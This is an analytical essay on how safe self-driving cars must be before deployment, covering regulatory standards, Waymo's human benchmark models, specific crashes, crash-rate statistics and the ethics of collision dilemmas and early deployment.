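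American law requires vehicle standards to be objective, and NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* describes the planned standards as the first in the world that could meet this requirement. A phrase like "careful and competent" would probably be too vague to meet it on its own. In the same announcement, the agency let the robotaxi company Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year commercially for two years under a temporary exemption, so for now American regulators rely on supervising the cars in use. None of these four authorities asks designers to know the right collision policy.

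### Building a careful driver in software

To measure a car against a careful and competent driver, someone must specify what that driver would do. Respondents to the British consultation mostly described behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and braking smoothly. The Dutch vehicle authority, in its planned assessment of automated lane keeping, defines the driver more precisely as one good enough to be admitted to the training programme for driving examiners. Engineers who want to compare a car with a person in thousands of emergencies need an even more exact definition, so they use a human benchmark model, a program that simulates the person's response.

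The best-documented example is Waymo's NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its simulated driver is never drunk, tired or distracted. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, call it an always-attentive driver "that does not exist in the human population". A test with the model has four steps:

1. Engineers reconstruct or invent a conflict in which another road user does something surprising. They put the simulated driver in the self-driving car's place, at the car's own speed and position.
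2. They estimate when the driver would respond. They mark the moment when the first surprising evidence appears and the moment when the danger is plain. The time between the two is the ramp-up time, and a longer ramp-up means a later response.
3. The simulated driver brakes, swerves left or swerves right. The engineers try all three and keep the one that turns out best.
4. They compare the car with the model on two counts, collisions and serious injuries, within groups of similar conflicts.

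For step 2, Waymo's researchers studied 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road, and fitted the line

response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time.

The formula would give a response time of 0.63 seconds if a truck lurched into the lane all at once, and 1.1 seconds if it drifted across over one second. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 6.5 metres further in the second case before its driver responded. These figures are only illustrative because the formula comes from rear-end conflicts.

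*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company sets a pass mark for the comparison. In every group of conflicts, the car must do at least as well as the simulated driver on both counts. A collision counts as a serious injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 5 per cent in a crash between vehicles, 10 per cent for an adult pedestrian or 1.5 per cent for a child. The simulated driver also reacts faster when the conflict involves a pedestrian or cyclist, which makes that part of the test harder for the car.

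Step 3 also makes the test harder for the car, because the simulated driver gets the best of three attempts, whereas a real driver has to pick a direction without knowing what the other vehicle will do. Johnson and colleagues criticised researchers for judging human drivers with hindsight, but here hindsight helps the simulated driver.

Scanlon and colleagues tried the method on 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and the model prevented 10. The software removed 93 per cent of the serious injury risk and the model 84 per cent. A difference of two crashes in 16 is small, though the software produced a lower injury risk than the model in every simulated conflict. All of the researchers worked for Waymo, which built both the model and the software.

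The benchmark gives little guidance on the truck case. Suppose, as before, that braking gives the occupant a 30 per cent risk of death and swerving gives the pedestrian a 20 per cent risk. Either action leads to one collision with a chance of serious injury above the threshold, so both score one collision and one serious injury event. A car that always protected its occupant would score the same as one that always protected the pedestrian. Kusano and colleagues also left out the risk that someone uninvolved in the original conflict would hit the car after it swerved into another lane. A car can therefore pass this test without its designers having justified their collision policy.

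### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 in the morning on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. She had got out of a car queuing on the other side of the road and run across between that car and a large SUV. She got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal crash investigators.

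Waymo reported in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. Using its peer-reviewed model, Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy it has at 14. If the model is right, the car's fast braking probably spared the girl a much worse injury.

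But in Waymo's published method, the simulated driver starts at the speed the car had chosen. Scanlon and colleagues say they designed the model to test only the last-second response, so it takes everything the car did beforehand as given. The engineer Philip Koopman objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that a careful and competent driver would have responded to the surroundings before any child appeared. It was drop-off time near a school, and NHTSA noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Koopman pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

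A short calculation supports him. Over a fixed distance, braking equally hard takes the same amount off the square of a car's speed, whatever speed it started from. The Waymo went from 17 mph to about 6, so a car that began braking at the same point could have stopped just before reaching the girl if it had been travelling at

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph.

The collision might have been prevented if the car had been going about one mile per hour slower. The calculation is rough, because a slower car would also have reached that point later, when the girl was somewhere else. Still, it shows how much a benchmark can leave out if it treats the approach speed as fixed. The limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. The investigators had not determined a probable cause when they published their account in March.

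In June 2026 Waymo announced a broader model, ReD (Reference Driver), which it developed with the Delft University of Technology. It simulates how a driver revises her beliefs as a situation develops and chooses between braking and swerving. According to Waymo (2026), it can also represent a competent driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict. One could use such a model to test whether 17 mph was too fast for that street. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can check at least part of a benchmark it uses to grade its own cars.

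Regulators' own models need checking as well. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, includes two models meant to represent competent and careful drivers. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, ran both on 38 real near-crashes in which another vehicle had cut in front of a volunteer's car. One model generally braked later than the volunteers and had three crashes that they had avoided. It waits until the other vehicle has moved 37.5 centimetres from the centre of its lane, takes another 1.15 seconds to respond, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The second model braked much earlier than the volunteers, and Olleja and colleagues judged it overly careful.

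Leaving out drivers who failed to avoid a crash can't make the volunteers look much better than they are, because only three of the 685 events from which the researchers drew their sample were crashes. A car could pass against the first model and fail against the second while driving in exactly the same way. "Careful and competent" becomes a usable standard only when somebody has checked the simulated driver against real ones.

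### How much safer people want the cars to be

Members of the public often ask for more than regulators do. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from self-driving or human-driven vehicles. They calculated that people would tolerate self-driving cars that were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's. Halving road deaths would therefore not be enough to meet either standard.

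British opinion was more moderate when the government proposed the careful and competent driver as its standard in an earlier consultation. Of respondents, 56 per cent were in favour and 39 per cent against, and some critics wanted a higher standard. The Department for Transport later commissioned workshops, where people accepted the standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's.

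In three studies with 4,566 participants, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) investigated why people make such demands. They found that people tend to distrust algorithms even when these perform well, and that most drivers think they are better than average. Someone who believes she drives more safely than others will see a car that is merely safer than average as less safe than she is. Svenson (1981) found that 93 per cent of his American participants and 69 per cent of his Swedish ones rated themselves more skilful than the median driver. At most half of any group can be above its median, so many of these participants were wrong.

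Some of the demand is reasonable, though. In the earlier example, 90 drivers in 100 were safer than the average because a few dangerous drivers had raised it. Each of the 90 had half the average number of crashes, so a careful driver would reduce her own risk by switching only if the car were more than twice as safe as the average driver. She can ask for that without overestimating her abilities, but the same reasoning doesn't justify asking for a car a hundred times as safe.

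These surveys help predict who will buy or ride in the cars, but they are weaker evidence of what designers owe to others. A sober driver is entitled to refuse a ride in a car that drives worse than she does. She has a weaker claim to keep that car from people whose alternative is a drunk driver, particularly since drunk drivers endanger her too. The participants judged overall safety, so their answers don't show how a car should divide risk between an occupant and a pedestrian.

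### Whether to hold machines to a stricter standard

In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin (2026) argues that society applies a deadly double standard. He describes a December blackout in San Francisco that cut power to some 130,000 homes and businesses. Waymo cars treated dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but some stopped at junctions with their hazard lights on while they waited for confirmation from remote staff, who couldn't keep up. None of the cars crashed, but the story was on the local news and a city supervisor called for a hearing. The deaths of about 115 Americans on an average day in crashes involving human drivers get no news coverage.

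Slotkin argues that we compare machines with an idealised version of ourselves, and that people die because this slows the adoption of safer technology. He is persuasive about crashes, since a death matters equally whoever was driving. The blackout is a less convincing example. One nervous driver who freezes at a dark junction is a nuisance, but dozens of cars that freeze for the same reason can block a street when an ambulance needs it. Holland & Knight report that NHTSA has warned of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency operations. Regulators therefore have reason to worry more about faults shared across a fleet than about those of individual drivers.

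A separate dispute is about how much algorithms should have to explain. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli and colleagues (2019) suspect that people ask too much of algorithms because they overestimate how well people can explain themselves. Much human decision-making is opaque, even to the person deciding. They conclude that algorithms should offer the kind of explanation we accept from one another, in terms of aims and beliefs, and that demands to explain a system's inner workings often go too far. By that standard, it would be enough in the truck case to say that the car stayed in its lane to avoid the person on the pavement.

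Pradhan's simulator study supports their view of people, since half of the drivers had not acted as they later recommended. Requiring drivers to describe their own reflexes accurately would exclude most people from getting a licence.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that a double standard of transparency is justified in two kinds of situation, where algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. They apply this argument to automated transport, and collision policies give a good reason to agree. When a driver says that she stayed off the pavement because someone was there, we can assume that she recognises people much as we do. A trained network might have stayed off because of a shadow that often appeared beside pedestrians in its training examples. The same explanation would seem to fit the car's behaviour, but the car could fail to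 avoid a pedestrian on a cloudy day, when there is no shadow.

Zerilli and colleagues are still right that a list of the network's millions of internal weights would help nobody. Engineers can instead test the explanation by rerunning the scene without the pedestrian, and then without the shadow. This test is stricter than anything we ask of a driver, but it is easy to run, it needs no agreement about ethics, and the result applies to every car that runs the software. If designers can easily meet a stricter demand and doing so prevents deaths, people's inability to meet it is a poor reason to drop it. Designers couldn't meet a demand for moral certainty, however, no matter how much effort they made.

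The fairest requirement therefore combines the third and fourth standards. A company should show that its car drives at least as safely as a careful and competent person, including in how it approaches a school or a narrow road with trucks. It should also give an independent reviewer a written collision policy, the reasons for it, and test results showing that the car follows it. The fifth standard alone would let a company ignore the pedestrian if its overall figures were good. A full public process is the best way to decide how much risk cars may put on bystanders, and its decision should bind designers once it is made. Until then, a designer can meet the combined requirement by explaining why her car brakes for the truck, how small the risk to the pedestrian would have to be for the car to swerve, and what evidence would make her change that threshold.

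## Deciding whether the car may be deployed

A company can write down its collision policy, show that its cars follow it, satisfy an outside reviewer and still be wrong about the truck. Whether it may deploy its cars then depends partly on how many people that mistake would kill compared with how many the cars would save by driving better than humans.

### What a wrong policy could cost

Suppose self-driving cars took over all driving in the United States. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), about 36,640 people died on the country's roads in 2025, a figure the agency expects to revise slightly in early 2027. The effect of the cars depends on three numbers:

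- r is the share of those deaths that the cars would prevent.
- q is the share of the remaining deaths that would occur in crash dilemmas if the cars had the right policy.
- m is the factor by which a wrong policy would multiply the deaths in dilemmas.

Deployment with a wrong policy saves lives on balance if

r > q(1 − r)(m − 1).

The left side is the share of today's deaths that the cars prevent, and the right side is the share that the wrong policy adds. If r is 0.5, q is 0.01 and m is 2, the cars prevent 18,320 deaths a year. Another 18,320 people die, 183 of them in dilemmas. The wrong policy doubles the deaths in dilemmas, adding 183 deaths, so the cars save 18,137 lives a year on balance.

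The margin is much smaller if the cars are barely safer than people. With r at 0.05 and m at 2, they prevent 1,832 deaths, but a wrong policy would cause more deaths than that once q passes 0.05 / 0.95, or about 5.3 per cent. The table gives the value of q at which a wrong policy would cancel out the benefit.

| Share of deaths prevented (r) | Wrong policy doubles dilemma deaths (m = 2) | Wrong policy multiplies them by ten (m = 10) |
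|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 11% | 1.2% |
| One third | 50% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 100% | 11% |

The third row reflects an older, fairly cautious estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* attributes only about a third of crashes to mistakes that a car would avoid just by perceiving more accurately and never being incapacitated. Developers would have to program cars specifically to avoid the rest.

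A factor of ten is probably too high for m. When braking gives the occupant a 30 per cent risk of death and swerving gives the pedestrian a 20 per cent risk, braking is only 1.5 times as deadly. With risks of 40 and 10 per cent, it is four times as deadly. In Lawlor's case of five passengers and a pedestrian with a 1 per cent risk, the deadlier choice is 180 times as deadly, but m could be close to 180 only if almost every dilemma were that lopsided.

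The same inequality holds when only a few self-driving cars are in use. As Templeton points out in *Yikes*, a small fleet prevents fewer deaths but also encounters correspondingly fewer dilemmas.

### How often dilemmas occur

Nobody has measured q. In the same post, Templeton supposes that there might be one dilemma for every 1,000 or 10,000 road deaths. He also guesses that there might be one in 100 billion miles. Americans now suffer 1.10 road deaths per 100 million miles, or about 1,100 per 100 billion, so this guess roughly matches his figure of one dilemma per 1,000 deaths. The match is weak evidence because both guesses are his own. Freewheeling's figure of one dilemma every 12 billion miles would mean one for every 132 deaths, or about 0.8 per cent of deaths if each dilemma killed one person.

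Templeton's main evidence is that he had never read of a death or serious injury in which a driver had no escape but could choose whom to hit. He thinks such a story would have made the news. Iagnemma, a former chief executive of the self-driving car company Motional, makes the same observation about news reports and court decisions in *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong*. He argues that such a choice would require a driver to notice the danger in time to consider alternatives, to have only one other path that also led to a fatal collision, and still to react fast enough to take it. He calls that combination "vanishingly unlikely".

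These conditions are met only when a driver recognises a dilemma and acts on it, which happens less often than the dilemma itself. No participant in Pradhan's simulator study described the oncoming truck as an ethical choice, and a driver who brakes in front of a real truck may never mention the person on the pavement. The crash report would then record a head-on collision. The absence of news stories is therefore weak evidence that dilemmas are rare, though it suggests that drivers seldom knowingly choose a victim.

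Crashes involving self-driving cars give a rough idea of how often a truck case might begin. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews the 78 crashes involving a driverless Waymo between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In four of them, an oncoming vehicle crossed into the Waymo's lane. The review mentions no bystander in any of the four, so they are at most possible dilemmas.

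That pool shrinks more slowly than the others as cars improve. Waymo estimates that human drivers covering the same distance as its cars would have had 13 head-on crashes in which an airbag went off. Its cars had nine, a difference that could be due to chance. For crashes between vehicles at intersections, the corresponding figures were 241 and 12. Head-on crashes make up about 11 per cent of the cars' airbag crashes, compared with 3 per cent of the human drivers'. If dilemmas follow the same pattern, q will rise as other deaths decline. If the cars halved deaths without preventing any dilemmas, Freewheeling's 0.8 per cent would become about 1.5 per cent.

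A rise in q would not by itself weaken the case for deployment. The right side of the inequality depends on q(1 − r), which is the number of dilemma deaths as a share of today's total, and that stays the same if the number of dilemmas does. Dilemmas would have to kill about 1,830 Americans a year, or five a day, to tip the balance against cars that prevent only 5 per cent of deaths. Templeton's guess implies about 30 a year and Freewheeling's figure about 280. Either could be far off, but five deaths a day would be hard to overlook, even in records that describe dilemmas badly.

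Researchers could replace these guesses with a measurement. Templeton recommends going through records of human crashes, but the self-driving cars' sensor logs would be better because they show who was standing on the path the car didn't take.

### What the safety records show

Most of the evidence about r comes from one company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about three, or 95 per cent fewer. They also had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury. In June, when the record covered just over 220 million miles, Waymo (2026) reported a 94 per cent reduction in the most serious crashes, so the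 result has been stable.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault and compares them with police records for ordinary streets in the same cities, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the number of injury crashes attributed to human drivers, because people don't report about a third of them. Those drivers include drunk and tired ones, so Waymo is comparing its cars with the average driver, not a careful one. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, and none of the cities gets much snow.

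In *Rise of the machines*, an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. The study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

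Some of the safety benefit arises because many driverless cars are empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the crashes of all American operators with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers and found that about half of the driverless cars had nobody inside. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 14 per cent of those involving an empty car, 44 per cent of those involving an occupied driverless car and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. Jang calculates that empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the difference in severity. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes, which is a good reason to think that empty cars explain only part of the improvement.

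The truck case is also simpler when the car is empty. With no occupant to protect, there is no reason for the car to swerve towards the pedestrian, although braking still leaves the truck driver at risk. A company could adopt that rule at once without settling the harder questions.

For other companies, r is unknown, and Waymo's results are not evidence that their cars are safe. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving cars from Cruise and 10 involving cars from Zoox, but neither company published the mileage needed to turn these counts into rates. Understanding AI found that Tesla had reported no injury crashes since August 2025, but that it removes almost all the important details from its reports. The Chinese service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government publishes no crash data.

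### Whether there are enough miles to judge deaths

The calculation concerns deaths, and even Waymo accepts that its cars haven't driven far enough to compare death rates. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. A fleet as deadly as the average driver would have about a 5 per cent chance of having no deaths over that distance, so even that record would only just count as evidence that the cars were safer.

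*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) describes a simple comparison by Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman. Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash about every 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for every death. But two crashes are far too few to establish a rate. The comparison also mixes units, because it counts vehicles in fatal crashes for Waymo but deaths for the country, and a two-car collision that kills one person involves two vehicles but only one death. Waymo explains this problem on its data page, where it counts vehicles in crashes for both its own cars and human drivers.

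Knowing that a car was involved in a crash is also little help in working out what it did. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reports that in August a car in Dallas struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. His death belongs in the statistics, because leaving out crashes that somebody else caused would make the cars' safety record look better than it is. But his death may have nothing to do with how well the Waymo drove.

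Koopman told Zipper that clear comparisons would become possible at around 2 billion miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so at that pace it would need over eight more years to reach that total. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, adds that most of Waymo's miles so far have been on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, while people also drive on much faster roads.

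The evidence therefore doesn't yet support a particular r for deaths nationwide. But it is hard to see how cars could have so few serious-injury crashes and still kill as many people on the same streets. It is reasonable to conclude that r is well above 0.05 there, and if it were 0.5, a policy that doubled the deaths in dilemmas could not cancel the benefit. Neither conclusion extends to motorways or to another company's cars.

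### Failures in unusual situations

The best-known failures involved no choice between victims. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it, and it then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived and received a settlement of roughly $10 million, according to Zipper. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the incident, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

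The car pulled over, which is sensible after most minor collisions but was a terrible response with a person underneath. Nobody would have been worse off if it had stayed still, and every moral theory discussed so far would have required that, so knowing the right collision policy would not have helped.

A Waymo made nearly the opposite mistake in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025. A teenager got out while the car was moving, and it ran over his foot at 4 mph and stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars less likely to move after a crash because of the Cruise crash. If so, the rule to stay still failed for the same reason as the rule to pull over, because the software applied it without recognising what was under the wheels.

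During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, some of Waymo's cars froze while they waited for remote staff. The difficulty was deciding when to go. The engineers had chosen a cautious response for a single car needing help and had apparently not allowed for many needing it at once. According to Slotkin, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections during the outage without a crash. In April 2026, Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan, China, some on motorways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

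Such stoppages can endanger people who never come near the cars. If a stopped car delays an ambulance and a patient dies, the death will not appear in any crash report. Neither Slotkin nor Zipper reports such a death, though Zipper describes a Waymo that drove through a crime scene where police had their guns drawn.

A stationary car can also cause a crash without being part of it. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not equipped for motorways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. About two minutes later, an SUV trying to pass it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two passengers complained of back pain. Waymo reported the crash to the government, but its comparison with human drivers leaves out collisions in which nothing touched its car. Police records leave out the same kind of collision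 for human drivers, so the comparison is consistent, but it misses a kind of harm that unusually cautious cars may cause more often than human drivers do.

Understanding AI concludes that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. This is little evidence of how rare dilemmas are, because if one occurred every 12 billion miles, a fleet that had driven 271 million miles would probably not have met any. But it suggests that developers should first fix cars stopping in the wrong places, since they can already see this problem and can correct it without agreeing about whose life comes first.

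Correcting such faults can be hard. Waymo recalled its cars' software in December 2025 after the cars drove past stopped school buses. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, NHTSA began examining on 6 November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. The law on passing school buses is clear and a test would show whether a car obeys it, so this fault involves no moral puzzle. Defenders who expect manufacturers to correct a bad collision policy later should not assume that one update will be enough.

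### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation counts all deaths equally. Suppose the right choice in the truck case is to brake, because a car must not shift its own danger onto a bystander, but the fleet is designed to swerve. Suppose also that all 183 dilemma deaths in the first example are occupants who die in truck cases when the cars brake. If braking carries a 30 per cent risk of killing the occupant and swerving a 20 per cent risk of killing a pedestrian, swerving would kill 122 pedestrians instead, and the calculation would count the wrong policy as saving 61 lives.

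A critic can correct this by giving the pedestrians' deaths more weight. If each counted three times as much as an occupant's, swerving would be worse by the equivalent of 183 deaths, which is still about 1 per cent of the lives the cars save. To cancel the whole benefit, each pedestrian's death would have to count about 150 times as much. Some people would reject any such weighting and hold that nobody may build a car that swerves into bystanders, however many lives it saves. Even they would only have a reason to require cars that brake instead, because a fleet that brakes would never do this and would still prevent the other 18,320 deaths.

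Other wrongs may not cause any deaths. A company may mislead regulators, as California concluded Cruise had done, and a car that passes a school bus endangers children even if it hits none. In a comment on his blog, Koopman predicts that society will compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time because the public will demand it, not because this does the most good. He is probably right about the public. Looking at single incidents can expose reckless behaviour before anyone is hurt, but it can't show whether the cars save lives, since nobody reports the crashes that the cars avoid.

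A lower total can also hide the kind of risk transfer that Hölzer warned about. Suppose that 800 car occupants and 200 pedestrians die each year in some region, and that self-driving cars reduce occupant deaths to 300 but raise pedestrian deaths to 250. Total deaths fall by 45 per cent, but pedestrians are in more danger than before. A regulator should therefore ask for a separate r for each group of road users.

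Waymo's record shows no such transfer of risk so far. Its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. The figures for cyclists are 9 and 65, and for motorcyclists 8 and 43. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often per mile than into the back of human-driven ones, even though a cautious car may brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it. Collisions from behind still made up 48 of the 78 crashes in Understanding AI's review, because other kinds of crash have fallen further. The injury figures cover all severities, so they don't show whether every group is also less likely to be killed.

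More driving could also cancel some of the benefit. Zipper argues that comfortable robotaxis will lead people to travel more by car, and Koopman prefers to count deaths per person rather than per mile. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by over 80 per cent before its service led to more crashes, which it considers unrealistic. This understates the company's case, because if its cars did all the driving and had 80 per cent fewer crashes per mile, people would have to drive five times as far to have as many crashes as before. But if cars prevented only 5 per cent of deaths per mile, 5.3 per cent more driving would cancel the gain. For such cars, extra traffic is probably a greater danger than a wrong collision policy.

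### Deploying early or waiting

Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how safe self-driving cars should be before consumers can use them. They compared allowing the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* reports that they used 500 scenarios, with different assumptions about how the cars would be introduced, adopted and improved. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios in the short term and in every scenario in the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports a difference of thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

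In the model, early deployment saves people who would otherwise die in the first years, and the cars improve faster because they are already on the road. The faster improvement is less certain, as the school bus example shows, because experience helps only if the company uses it to make a fix that works.

The same reasoning applies to delaying deployment to find the right collision policy. In the first example, with r at 0.5 and q at 0.01, keeping the cars off the road for a year would lead to 18,137 more deaths, and having the right policy would then save 183 lives a year. It would take 99 years to save as many lives as the delay had lost. Templeton concludes that nobody should accept any delay to work on dilemmas, and in this example he is clearly right. If the cars prevented only 5 per cent of deaths, however, the lives saved would match those lost in just over four years, provided that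 a year's delay was long enough to find the right policy. With the same 5 per cent but Templeton's own guess of one dilemma per 1,000 deaths, it would take about half a century. In practice, a company can usually deploy its cars and keep working on the policy, so waiting makes sense only if the company could not safely change the policy later.

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard argued in 2017 that it is unethical to sell driverless cars as long as they are more dangerous than human drivers. They care particularly about the risk to people outside the car. A car that is 10 per cent safer than the average driver would pass both their test and RAND's if it also made those people safer, although the two views sound opposed. Sparrow and Howard also argue that once driverless cars are safer for others, it should become illegal for people to drive. The human-driver reply would then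 fail at its first step, because states would no longer be right to let people drive.

The two positions conflict over cars that are not yet safe but would improve by being used. Suppose such cars would cause 10 per cent more deaths than human drivers for two years, but would then reach half the human death rate five years sooner than if they had stayed on test tracks. If they did all the driving, they would cause about 7,300 extra deaths and later prevent about 91,600. If only the number of lives matters, they should be deployed. Sparrow and Howard's principle forbids this, and the principle seems right here, because people who never agreed to take part in the experiment would die so that others could be safer later. Kalra and Groves don't defend deploying such cars, since even their early policy requires cars to be safer than the average driver.

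Both tests require a rate, which can't be calculated without mileage. On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars pass on city streets, though the question of deaths is still open. Tesla and Zoox may pass as well, but they have not published the figures needed to tell. A regulator could require those figures now, even if philosophers still disagree about the truck case.
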